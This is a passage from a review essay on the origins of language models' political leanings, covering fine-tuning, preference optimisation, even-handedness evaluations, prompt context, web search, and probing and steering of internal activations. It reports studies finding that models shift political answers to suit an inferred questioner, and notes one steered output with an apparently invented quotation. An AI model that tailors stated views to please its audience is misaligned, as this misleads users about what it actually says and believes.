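drift time = training steps until the stance comes close to its peak or low point / all training steps

A drift magnitude of 0.38 for "neutral" means neutral answers became 38 percentage points more likely. A drift time of 0.09 means the stance's probability came within the margin of error of its extreme value after 9 per cent of the training.

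Those are the actual figures for the smaller Llama model's answers on immigration after fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5. After the same base model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers, its neutrality rose by only 0.01, while its support for immigration rose by 0.15. The datasets differ in the same way. Of the examples related to the test questions, 72.3 per cent of WildChat's were neutral and 67 per cent of Alpaca's were supportive.

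The people who assembled these datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, but the models also quickly picked up positions on immigration. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers in WildChat, so models trained on that dataset were also learning the habits of an older assistant. Rozado had suggested that models from different companies might lean the same way because they had learned from ChatGPT's answers, although he doubted that this could explain every model he tested.

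The experiment also weakens the idea that fine-tuning merely reveals a tendency the base model already had, because the two datasets produced different tendencies in the same base model. But the difference was between neutral and supportive answers, not left-wing and right-wing ones. Alpaca's examples were supportive across topics, which may reflect a general habit of agreeing.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference optimisation to the fine-tuned models. They used two popular collections of ranked answers, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and three methods: PPO, the classic method with a reward model; DPO; and SimPO, a variant of DPO that does not use the earlier copy of the model as a baseline. They conclude that this stage causes "minimal to no value drift", but their figures are less uniform. With UltraFeedback, support for immigration rose by 0.02 under DPO and 0.18 under SimPO, and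 support for action on climate change rose by 0.01 and 0.27 respectively. Some of these changes are larger than the effect of Alpaca on immigration. It seems fairer to say that ordinary preference data usually changes stances less than fine-tuning does, with exceptions.

The likely reason is that the preferred and rejected answers in these collections mostly take the same position and differ in length, tone or style. To test this, the team built a set of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer in favour of a position and one against. They always marked the supportive answer as preferred in one version of the training and the opposing answer in the other.

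With this contrast in the data, the training method made a large difference. On immigration, PPO left the smaller Llama model's support almost unchanged, because it penalises any move away from the fine-tuned model. DPO produced a drift of 0.53 towards support when the data favoured support. When the data favoured opposition, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards it, since DPO works best on answers that were already fairly likely under the fine-tuned model. SimPO, which stops widening the gap between two answers once the preferred one is ahead by a fixed margin, produced a drift of 0.15 towards support.

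*Digital Pantheon* (2026) trains models to speak for political parties and relies on the same property of DPO. Its developers first fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B on answers in a party's voice, then used DPO to penalise neutral and opposing replies. They argue that fine-tuning alone would give the model a party's style without removing its tendency to be neutral. This is their reason for the design, not a measured result, and it implies a weaker effect of fine-tuning than Bhatia and colleagues found in their experiments.

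A model can shift to the left without reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 70B moved left on both voter surveys, although Meta, as Tam notes, used no reinforcement learning at any stage of Llama 3.1's post-training. The company instead repeated rounds of supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling (generating several answers and keeping the best as new examples) and DPO.

It is still unknown how much of a commercial model's lean comes from fine-tuning. Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left pretraining out of their study and used small models and public datasets. They point to later work by Engels and colleagues, who found that supervised fine-tuning also drives the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini. For political answers, the closest evidence from a full-scale pipeline is the make-up of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, which leans further left than its web text.

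### Training a model to be even-handed

In the cases so far, models mostly picked up political habits from data meant for something else, but developers also shape political answers on purpose, partly out of concern that models could influence voters. In an experiment with political chats, Potter and colleagues found that Biden's lead among the 935 American voters taking part grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points, although nobody had told the models to persuade. Aldahoul and colleagues later found no detectable effect on voters' attitudes unless the prompt told the model to argue for one side. Developers also face political pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was advertising its neutrality while the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI".

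Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes "character training", in which the company writes down traits it wants the model to have, then uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that come closer to them. One trait is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Another is to give information and different perspectives on subjects such as abortion and gun control without taking sides. Anthropic has trained models on traits of this kind since early 2024, and it repeats the main principles in the system prompt of its own app. So when Claude refuses to take sides on abortion, it is at least partly doing what Anthropic trained it to do.

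To check the result, Anthropic ran its paired-prompt test with 1,350 pairs of prompts across 150 topics. A pair might request one essay for a policy and another against it. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded whether the two answers were equally detailed, engaged and well supported. It also recorded whether answers acknowledged the other side and whether the tested model refused.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97 per cent of the pairs, Grok 4 on 96, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94, GPT-5 on 89 and Llama 4 on 66. Anthropic considers the top four equivalent. The models acknowledged the other side much less often, with Opus 4.1 highest at 46 per cent. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9 per cent for Llama 4.

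The grader belongs to the same family as two of the models it graded, so it could be biased towards them. Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample too, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85 per cent of the time. The appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two models disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer called the issue complex instead of doing what the user had asked, while Claude marked such pairs down.

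A more serious gap is that Anthropic did not publish scores for the same model with and without character training, so readers can't separate the training's effect on the model's views from the effect of everything else that went into the model. The models also ran under different conditions, with system prompts for Claude, Grok 4 and Llama 4 but none for GPT-5 and Gemini. Anthropic says a system prompt can change the result appreciably. The topics were mainly American, and each test was a single exchange.

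Later models score about the same. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. However, a model can treat two requests equally and still have a political lean. Aldahoul and colleagues placed Sonnet 4.6 near the average weak Democrat when it had to answer as a voter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, again lists a political even-handedness test and says post-training is aimed at the values in the company's constitution, its published statement of how Claude should behave.

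OpenAI's evaluation scores single answers instead of pairs. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), by Phan, Kim and colleagues outside the companies, provides the before-and-after comparison that Anthropic's test lacks. They looked for slants in how models treat matching subjects. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique when asked to attack Christianity, but when asked to attack Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack and offered a more qualified critique.

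They then trained Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning on about 1,000 prompts. On half the prompts, a judge model rewarded direct, substantial help. On the rest, the reward multiplied a score for balance by a score for helpfulness, so a useless answer got no reward, however balanced it was. Rewarding only balance teaches a model to hedge about everything, and rewarding only helpfulness teaches it to argue whatever the user wants.

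On the team's own test, symmetry of tone rose from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent and helpfulness from 51.6 to 95.1 per cent. On Anthropic's public set of paired prompts, even-handedness rose from 82 to 98 per cent, higher than every larger commercial model they tried. The team also tested Anthropic's system prompt for even-handedness on Claude models. It was much less effective, making the tone more symmetrical but reducing helpfulness by about as much.

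This is good evidence that a small amount of post-training can change how a model handles political requests. The trainers still decide what counts as balanced. The judge looked for the midpoint between a left-wing and a right-wing sample answer, both written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, so any slant in those samples would carry over. It is less clear whether the training changed the model's political positions. Phan and colleagues also had the model choose between American policy proposals, and they report that its preferences became more centrist, but in the caption to their chart they describe the model as staying within the same range as before.

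## The case that views are formed when the model answers

A language model has no separate list of opinions that a researcher could read without asking a question, and every question comes with a wording, an answer format and some hint of who is asking. On the strongest version of the answer-time position, a model therefore has no single ideology. It has a set of answer distributions, one for each combination of role, wording and context:

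p(answer | question, context)

An ideology score describes only the contexts that the researcher tried, and the same weights could produce a different score in other contexts. Some of the evidence for the rival positions is consistent with this. With no training between answers, Tam's base model wrote like a progressive about abortion and like a Republican about Medicare, and GLM 5 Turbo was conservative as a legislator and liberal as a voter.

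### Who seems to be asking

People often adjust their survey answers to suit the interviewer. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether models do something similar. In April 2026 they asked six models from five developers 1,643 political questions, with no introduction from the questioner. They then repeated 587 of the questions under six conditions that differed only in how the questioner introduced themselves. The two rounds produced 30,990 responses.

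Most of the repeated questions came from Pew surveys of Americans, and the researchers chose the 500 on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. For each question, they checked whether the model's answer was closer to those of Democratic or Republican respondents. They measured closeness with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability has to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn one distribution into the other.

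| Introduction | Questions on which models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| "I'm an AI audit researcher from a university..." | Within 5 points of no introduction |
| "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view..." | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican, I want your view..." | 14–43% |

The conservative introduction reduced the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and moved all six to the Republican side. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six crossed to the right of centre, while GPT-4o moved right but stayed left of centre.

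The progressive introduction had a much smaller effect. Törnberg and Schimmel report that the rightward shift was eight times as large as the leftward one, but this ratio is unstable because the leftward shift is close to zero. The ratio is about 13 in a second analysis in the same study, and only about three in the percentages above. A model whose answers already match Democrats' on three questions in four also has little room to move further left.

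They attribute the asymmetry to a bare questionnaire already suggesting a left-leaning questioner. When they asked the models to describe the person behind the questions, 94 per cent of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst, usually because of the multiple-choice format. They also asked which answer that person wanted to hear. With no introduction, the models named the Democratic answer 75 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent when the questioner was introduced as progressive and 19 per cent when introduced as conservative. If this explanation is right, part of the left lean in earlier studies came from the models adapting their answers to the researchers.

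The conservative shift is strong evidence that context matters, but the evidence that models infer a left-wing auditor is weaker. The models placed the unnamed questioner at an average of 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the middle. When a model picks the Democratic answer as the one the questioner wants, it may also just be picking its own most likely answer.

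A further test replaced the supposed auditor with people who have no obvious politics. On the 30 most partisan questions, the models' average distance from Democratic respondents was 0.26 when the asker gave no introduction. It was 0.25 when the asker was a student doing civics homework, 0.29 for both an "ordinary American" and a retiree, and 0.72 for the conservative Republican. If the models leaned left mostly because they were adapting to a left-leaning academic, they should have given an ordinary American noticeably different answers.

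A model could also read the conservative introduction, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", as an instruction to answer like a conservative, although it only describes the questioner. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the effect, but argue that it can't explain all of it. The models that started furthest left moved the most to the right (a correlation of 0.80), whereas they would expect a model with a firm ideology to resist the instruction. But if all the models played a conservative equally well, they would finish in the same place, and the one that started furthest left would still move the most. The correlation therefore doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, and it is based on only six models.

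### Political examples in the prompt

Users also reveal their politics through what they have already said in a conversation. Bianchi and colleagues imitated this with their politically slanted sample questions and answers. Their test had 200 yes-or-no questions, half about economic freedom and half about personal freedom. They defined a model's plasticity as the difference between its answers after left-wing examples and after right-wing ones, so the measure does not depend on the model's initial leaning.

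A system prompt that listed an ideology's positions on nine topics worked no better than one that only named the ideology. But the effect of the examples grew steadily as the researchers went from one example to nine. The answer-time position predicts this pattern, because each example adds evidence about which answers fit the context.

The researchers then reversed the meaning of the test questions, so that "yes" became the answer against freedom. A model that had picked up an ideology from the examples should have reversed its answers too. Most models moved the wrong way, and only GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and the small Gemma 2 model behaved as expected. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that models had seen similar questionnaires in training. The examples may also have changed how readily the models said "yes", whatever the question meant. In either case, a change in score did not always mean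 that a model's political position had changed.

A final experiment mixed both versions of the questions, used nine examples and added larger models. GPT-5 mini and nano adapted on both economic and personal questions, in all six languages tested. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 moved much less, mainly on personal freedom, and Llama 3.3 70B hardly moved in English. The researchers conclude that newer frontier models adapt reliably and that small and older ones do not. Size alone can't be the reason, since Llama 3.3 70B is far larger than Gemma 2 2B. The contrast between old and new also depends on GPT-5 mini and nano, which are from the same company.

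### Wording and format

Some variation in answers comes from the random choice of words, which could also explain the differences described above. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, separated this randomness from the effect of the prompt. They gave the test to four small instruct models, using ten prompt wordings and two values for each of three settings that control how a model picks its words. The settings made almost no difference, with one significant effect in one model. The wording had a strong effect on economic scores and a less consistent one on social scores. Context therefore changes the answers systematically, and a researcher can't remove the effect by repeating the same question.

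Kamal and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on eight datasets, four political and four neutral, and ran the test again, for 2,693 completed tests in all. The scores often shifted, but about as often after neutral text as after political text. Llama 3's social score, for example, changed significantly after all four neutral datasets and three of the four political ones. Neutral text contains no politics to absorb, so some of the movement must reflect how the model handles the questionnaire. Comparisons of base and instruct models face the same problem. The result doesn't show that political content is irrelevant, because Kamal and colleagues counted significant shifts without checking whether each one matched the slant of the text. Summarising or classifying a political article also doesn't teach a model to argue for the article's position, whereas the example answers in the experiments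 by Bhatia and colleagues do.

Free-text answers avoid the questionnaire format but still depend on how researchers write the prompts. Many studies fill in a template such as "Write an essay about X". *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compares templated prompts with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in the style of real user requests. Human judges found the synthetic prompts about as plausible as real ones and the templated prompts less plausible. Chalkidis gave both kinds to GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.3, and three other models scored the answers from −2 to 2, with 0 as neutral.

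When the prompts asked for information about climate change without taking a side, GPT-5.4 mini's answers averaged −1.63 with templates and −0.39 with synthetic prompts, where negative scores indicate support for urgent action. The template included the phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which already assumes that a response is needed. Across 18 supposedly neutral combinations of topic and task, the average distance from neutral was 0.48 with templates and 0.07 with synthetic prompts. Climate change and the war in Ukraine accounted for 85 per cent of that gap, so poor wording does not inflate every result equally. On those two topics, a study based on templates would have attributed to the model a slant that came mostly from the wording of the prompts.

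How strongly GPT-5.4 mini took sides also depended on the task. It did so most when a user asked for a one-sided piece of writing, and instruction-following explains this better than any view of the model's own.

### The Washington Post audit

A public dispute in 2026 concerned the same problem. The Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots and recorded whether they presented left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43 per cent and Grok 4.3 in 40 per cent. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says is built on "conservative principles" in its advertising, did so in 50 per cent. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 per cent of its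 answers.

The Post had told the models to use no more than 30 words and write at a ninth-grade level. A critic who repeated the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got similar results with those instructions. But removing the word limit lowered GPT-5.5's share of purely left-leaning answers to 62 per cent, and removing all the instructions lowered it to 34 per cent. Claude's share fell from 38 per cent to 17 per cent without the word limit and to 9 per cent without any of the instructions. Few people limit a chatbot to 30 words when they ask about gun control, so the critic's tests without the limit are closer to ordinary use.

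The critic then dropped questions where few of one party's voters hold the position assigned to them, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. This brought the figures down to 16 per cent for GPT-5.5 and zero for Claude. This step changed the questions rather than the format, so it shows a different weakness in the audit. The Decoder similarly objects that some positions classed as right-wing conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights.

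The Post's result still has some value. Gemini presented both sides within 30 words, so the limit did not force any model to be one-sided. A short answer may also show which argument a model chooses when it has room for only one. Longer answers mostly restored the missing arguments but did not remove the preference. Under the critic's stricter scoring, which counted any sign of preference, 73 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers still leaned at least slightly left.

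### What web search adds

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so the context can include pages that neither the user nor the developer chose. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) studied this during Japan's February 2026 general election. They sent 36,300 descriptions of imaginary voters to five chatbot set-ups from OpenAI, Google and xAI, all with web search, and asked which of 11 parties each voter should support. The profiles varied in gender, region, urban or rural home, and opinion on one of 12 issues, except for a control group that gave no opinion.

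When the voter stated no opinion, the chatbots did not share a lean to the left. GPT-4o mini and the two versions of Grok recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party in 41 to 50 per cent of cases, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused more than half the time. Adding one left-wing opinion, opposition to amending Japan's pacifist constitution, raised recommendations for the Communist Party by 37 to 98 percentage points. The voter's gender had a much smaller effect, changing recommendations for the Liberal Democrats by at most 7 points.

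Miyazaki and Hall point to the pages available to the chatbots to explain why the Communists benefited so much. The Communist Party runs an open website with its own newspaper, whereas major Japanese newspapers block AI companies' web crawlers. Party websites, mainly the Communists', were the largest type of source in 42 per cent of GPT-5 mini's responses. Matching voters to policies can't explain why the party benefited so much, because at least one other party, usually the Social Democrats, shared each of its left-wing positions.

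Several of the researchers' own results suggest that search is only part of the cause. The version of Grok restricted to web pages relied mostly on national newspapers, yet it recommended the Communists to opponents of constitutional change more often than GPT-5 mini did. Letting the same underlying model also search posts on X changed no party's overall share by more than two points. In the clearest test, in March, the researchers retested four models with search switched off. The link between left-wing opinions and the Communist Party remained in all four, though it became much weaker in GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

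Newer models showed the same pattern. A left-wing opinion raised GPT-5.4's Communist recommendations by 56 points with search and 60 without, and Claude Opus 4.6's by 43 with search and 42 without. Because the effect was about as large without search, these models must already have had the association in their weights. The party's open website could also have supplied some of their training text, which would make this partly a pretraining effect, but the study did not examine training data.

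### Default and spread

The Japanese results illustrate the main objection to the answer-time position, which is that context moves answers around a default but doesn't explain the default itself. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on earlier models, had already reported that models tended to repeat the political leaning of the text they received, but that some stances were more probable than others from the start.

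An example with two imaginary models shows why a single score can't capture both. The figures measure support for a larger welfare state, from −1 (opposed) to 1 (in favour).

| Who is asking | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| A student | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| A progressive | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A conservative | 0.3 | −0.9 |
| **Average** | **0.4** | **0.4** |
| **Spread** | **0.07** | **0.75** |

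The spread here is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. For Model B it is

√((0.4² + 0.4² + 0.5² + 1.3²) / 4) ≈ 0.75

The two models have the same average, but Model A gives nearly everyone the same answer and Model B reverses its position for conservatives. An audit that used only the first row would report that B is twice as left-wing as A. The average ideology of a model like B also depends partly on who uses it. If conservatives made up half of all users and the other three groups shared the rest equally, B's average would fall to −0.03, while A's would hardly change, at 0.37.

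The six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested gave nearly the same answers to different questioners with no stated politics, but their answers changed sharply for a declared conservative. The change undermines the idea of a fixed ideology, while the similar answers show a stable default across several ordinary contexts. Defenders of the answer-time position can reply that a default is only the answer to one sort of prompt, and that no prompt is truly neutral. That is a fair point about measurement, but it doesn't explain why models from five developers all leaned the same way when questioners hadn't stated their politics.

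Bianchi and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.3 70B the same kind of examples, and one model adapted while the other mostly didn't. That difference must come from how their developers built and trained them.

Prompts can also shift a model's views more easily in one direction than the other. Chalkidis found that GPT-5.4 mini was almost exactly neutral when given synthetic prompts with neutrally worded requests for information about immigration. Prompts with a favourable slant moved it to −0.78, towards more open immigration, but prompts with a restrictive slant left it at −0.04. On most of his topics, the model shifted towards the user's view only when that was the side it already tended to favour.

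This result seems to contradict the large rightward shift that Törnberg and Schimmel observed, but the two experiments differ in important ways. Törnberg and Schimmel stated the user's politics outright and required a multiple-choice answer, on questions where the models already leaned left. The other experiment implied the user's opinion through the wording of the request and let the model write freely, and its answers started out near neutral. A stated identity may work partly as an instruction, while a slanted question leaves the model freer to answer as it usually does. Under that weaker pressure, the direction in which the model's answers shifted revealed a preference that the neutral prompts had not.

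## Whether a neutral answer means the model holds no view

The main evidence for the pretraining and post-training positions can both be right, though the findings seem to conflict. Ceron and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the stances of the Olmo 3 base model and those in its pretraining text. Aldahoul and colleagues found that most base models scored near the political centre, while their instruct versions scored well to the left. A correlation doesn't depend on how large the scores are, so a base model's stances can closely follow its pretraining text even if its scores are all near the centre.

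### A lean too weak to show in the score

The figures in this example are invented. They run from −1 (opposed) to 1 (in favour).

| Policy | Training text | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| Minority rights | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Welfare spending | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| Foreign aid | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Tighter borders | −0.1 | −0.02 | −0.1 |
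| Longer prison sentences | −0.2 | −0.04 | −0.2 |
| Spending cuts | −0.4 | −0.08 | −0.4 |
| Deregulation | −0.4 | −0.08 | −0.4 |
| **Average lean to the left** | **0.35** | **0.07** | **0.35** |

The last row gives the average score after reversing the sign of the four right-wing policies. Each of the base model's stances is one fifth as strong as the text's. Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves Pearson's r unchanged, so both models' scores have a correlation of exactly 1 with the text's. Yet a survey would place the base model almost at the centre and the instruct model well to the left. If real models behaved like this, pretraining would set the direction of the lean, and post-training would add most of its strength.

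The survey results don't quite fit this explanation. Keeping only each model's most common answer, as Aldahoul and colleagues did, tends to exaggerate a weak preference, and their check on the order of the options makes random choice unlikely. More likely, the base models gave firm answers that pointed in different directions. A model that takes the left-wing side on six statements about welfare and the right-wing side on four also gets an average of 0.2, even if it answers each one the same way every time.

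Incoherent answers average out to the centre too. Debevc and colleagues expected near-centre results from the smallest models to often reflect a weak response to the questions' content rather than moderate views. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, cites work in which models' survey answers became statistically random after researchers corrected for the models' preference for options in certain places in the list. But random answers would not follow the training text issue by issue, so the Olmo result is evidence of a real pattern in at least one base model.

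### Political directions inside a model

Because a central score has many possible causes, some researchers also examine the model's internal state. When a model processes text, each layer produces activations, long lists of numbers that encode what the model has extracted from the text so far. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. For example, sentences about being happy or joyful fall towards one end of a direction, and sentences about being sad or angry towards the other. Researchers call this a linear representation because a weighted sum of the activations is enough to read the concept. A classifier that computes such a sum is a linear probe.

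Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for a left-right direction in three small chat models. They had each model begin a statement by each of 552 American politicians and recorded the activations of its 1,024 attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. For each head, they fitted a probe to predict the politician's ideology score, which political scientists calculate from votes in Congress. When the best probes ranked politicians they had not been fitted to, the correlation with the actual ranking was about 0.85, compared with about 0.15 for probes fitted to shuffled scores. More flexible, non-linear probes did little or no better than linear ones.

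To test whether the models had only memorised the politicians' records, the researchers applied the same probes, without refitting, to 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated with analysts' ratings of the outlets' slant at between 0.72 and 0.80, so the probes had detected something more general than the records of individual politicians.

This is evidence of political knowledge, which is different from a political lean. A model needs to tell Elizabeth Warren's positions from Rand Paul's in order to write convincingly about either, and it could do so without favouring one of them.

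The researchers then used the directions for steering. While the model wrote, they replaced the activation x of the most predictive heads with

x + α × σ × θ

where θ is the direction the probe found, σ is the usual spread of that head's activations, and α sets the strength of the push. Negative values of α push towards liberal text and positive values towards conservative text. The researchers produced 1,134 short statements on nine issues, varying α and the number of heads they steered. With 64 or more heads, α correlated with the political slant of the text at 0.61 for Llama 2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. Steering fewer heads had a weaker effect. Steering even worked on events later than Llama 2's training data. Given a neutral summary of the 2023 American car workers' strike and a push to the right, the model called the strike unnecessary. It could not have memorised that opinion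 about the event.

Without steering, the statements sounded liberal on average. But when the models wrote ordinary essays about the same issues, the probes' average scores were very slightly conservative, between 0.05 and 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. The difference in prompts could explain this mismatch, since only the statements had to begin with "I believe that", but it could also mean that a probe's zero point is not the political centre.

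### *The Neutral Mask*

Kim and colleagues tested only post-trained models. Tam compared the internals of Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training.

Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the instruct model and trained the probe on the activations at layer 18 of 32 to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones. Given one random tweet from each party, the probe scores the Republican one higher about 94 per cent of the time. Tam then gave both versions of the model 84 unfinished sentences about politics, history, science and everyday matters such as cooking a steak, and computed the probe's score for each.

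| | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest score | −0.50 and 1.25 | −0.01 and 0.39 |
| Average score | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Different features active across the prompts | 706 | 244 |
| Five policy features | Active on some prompts | Never active |

The range of scores narrowed more than fourfold from the base model to the instruct model. The base model's highest score came from one prompt, about the conservative Heritage Foundation. Without that prompt, the base model's standard deviation would be about 0.20, still almost three times the instruct model's.

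Nearly all the instruct model's scores were on the Republican side of zero, although its text was balanced. Tam attributes about two thirds of this offset to a constant that reflects the average congressional tweet. Most of the features' contribution came from one that responds to formal text with numbered points, a style more common in the Republican tweets. The offset is therefore weak evidence about the model's politics.

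The features in the table come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into parts that a person can often interpret. Tam's autoencoder has 32,768 features, of which only 64 are active at a time. Tam read the 30 tweets that most strongly activated each leading feature and identified five features with clear political content, such as attacks on the Biden administration or progressive advocacy. All five were at zero in the instruct model on every prompt.

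In a final experiment, Tam added single features to the activations while the models wrote. The base model called diversity programmes in the federal government "a joke" with the anti-Biden feature and a moral imperative with a progressive one. The instruct model gave an even-handed description both times. Tam concludes that post-training leaves the partisan structure intact but stops it from affecting the answer, so the neutral answer hides it.

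The evidence that neutral answers mask a partisan view is limited. It comes from one small model, and Tam trained the probe only on the instruct version. The base model may represent partisanship along a different direction, and Tam accepts that its scores can't be read as partisan without a probe trained on the base model itself. The feature labels depend on one person's reading of the tweets, and the feature labelled as social justice advocacy was also active on prompts about healthy breakfasts and buying a car.

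The inactive features are also easy to over-interpret. They did not activate on 84 short openings, but most of those openings contain no partisan argument. Tam found the same features in the instruct model's own activations as it processed partisan tweets, so post-training had not removed or disabled them.

### What steering proves

An earlier experiment on the same instruct model makes it unlikely that the path is completely cut. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, pushed the activations along the whole partisan direction instead of adding one feature. When pushed left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with a claim that every American would get comprehensive insurance. The completion when pushed right included a prediction of "a nightmare for taxpayers" and an apparently invented quotation attributed to a Republican congressman.

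*The Neutral Mask* treats this as a way around the model's guardrails. The size of the push may also matter. At the strongest setting in the later experiment, the anti-Biden feature shifted the partisan score by 1.46, compared with 12 for the full direction. So the instruct model's resistance to single features may only mean that post-training made it harder to shift.

With the direction removed, the model completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with a plain biographical description, but it completed "Medicare for All would" with an attack on government control of medicine. In the later study, the instruct model completed the Medicare prompt with a neutral description without any intervention. If the direction carried the model's partisanship, removing it should not have produced a more partisan answer. Tam suggests that partisanship may take up several directions, that later layers may restore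 it, or that a lean may be spread throughout the weights. The two studies may also have formatted the prompts differently, and a chat model often behaves more like a base model without its usual chat formatting.

Unlike a probe alone, successful steering shows that a direction can cause changes in the text. It also shows that the model can write in both political voices, but not which one it uses by default or when it learned either. A direction found in an instruct model could come from pretraining, post-training or both. The base model's response to Tam's features is better evidence on timing because that model had no post-training, but it is still evidence of an ability rather than a preference.

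A single direction also doesn't control all political behaviour. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2026) steered three models and had them judge whether 240 statements were biased. When steered to the left, Llama 2 labelled more of the same statements conservative, as if its reference point for the centre had moved. Simulated votes hardly changed. Models told to answer as liberals chose Joe Biden over Donald Trump at every steering strength, and steering Llama 2 to the right made it more likely to choose Biden when playing a conservative. In Llama 3.1, the effect on bias judgements could reverse depending on how many attention heads Zhang steered.

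One reason may be that a single left-right axis can confuse separate political concepts, as Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*. They use several dimensions instead. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) used a simple form of steering to shift models' political answers in several languages. But Kim and colleagues report, in slides presenting their study, that their probes had only modest success predicting political perspectives from other countries.

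The internal state also depends on the prompt, so reading it cannot rule out that views are shaped at answer time. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) asked models to adopt a liberal or a conservative viewpoint and compared their representations of 10,000 common English words. The viewpoint changed how the words related to one another, and representations that matched the persona formed in the second half of the model's layers. A probe applied to a model with no persona therefore measures its state only in that context.

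### Balanced in open text, left-leaning when forced to choose

Tam's instruct model wrote balanced text, whereas instruct models lean left on most questionnaires. Tam argues that the format explains the difference, because a model that can't give a balanced answer may pick options that the test happens to score as progressive, even if it has no underlying political orientation.

Models often avoid choosing a side when they can. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave ten models the Political Compass propositions with the usual four options but no instruction to pick one. Four of the models never gave a valid answer, and the highest rate of valid answers for any model was 76 per cent. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 63 presented both sides and 22 argued for one. The researchers argue that if a model picks a side only under pressure, its choice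 is weak evidence of its politics.

They also asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 switched sides from its multiple-choice answer on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. On economic questions, about two thirds of the switches were to the right, so both models had looked more left-wing in multiple choice than in their writing.

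Every one of these switches was from agreement to disagreement, which suggests that the models tended to agree with whatever proposition appeared above a list of options. *Framing the Narrative* used open text alongside multiple choice partly for this reason. The format of a question can thus distort a score considerably. In a separate test with ten slightly different wordings, GPT-3.5's economic score ranged from about −1.5 to −3.2. But neither model ever left the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, so the wording changed only the strength of the lean.

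A common defence of forced-choice tests is that different tests give similar results. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) justifies its use of the Political Compass with Rozado's finding that models lean the same way on a range of questionnaires. This is a weak reply to Tam, because those questionnaires also make models choose from a list.

The comparison of base and instruct models is a better reply. Both versions answered the same voter survey with the same two options, so the format by itself cannot explain the difference between them. Tam partly allows for this by describing the forced answers as a joint effect of post-training and question wording. But if post-training helps determine which side the model picks when it has to pick one, the model has a political tendency, even if it doesn't show in most conversations.

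Models also show a lean in open-ended tests. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) took writing requests from real chatbot conversations and turned them into 1,000 templates, such as "write a blog about". They combined each template with each of 212 issues, named the issues in neutral terms and did not ask for an opinion. The eight models they tested included Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model in Tam's study.

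The researchers counted a model as having a default stance on an issue if at least half its texts took the same position. Llama 3.1 8B had one on 156 of the 212 issues.

| Default stance of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Number of issues |
|---|---|
| Only or mostly in favour | 57 |
| Neutral or ambivalent | 55 |
| Mostly or only against | 43 |
| Refusal | 1 |
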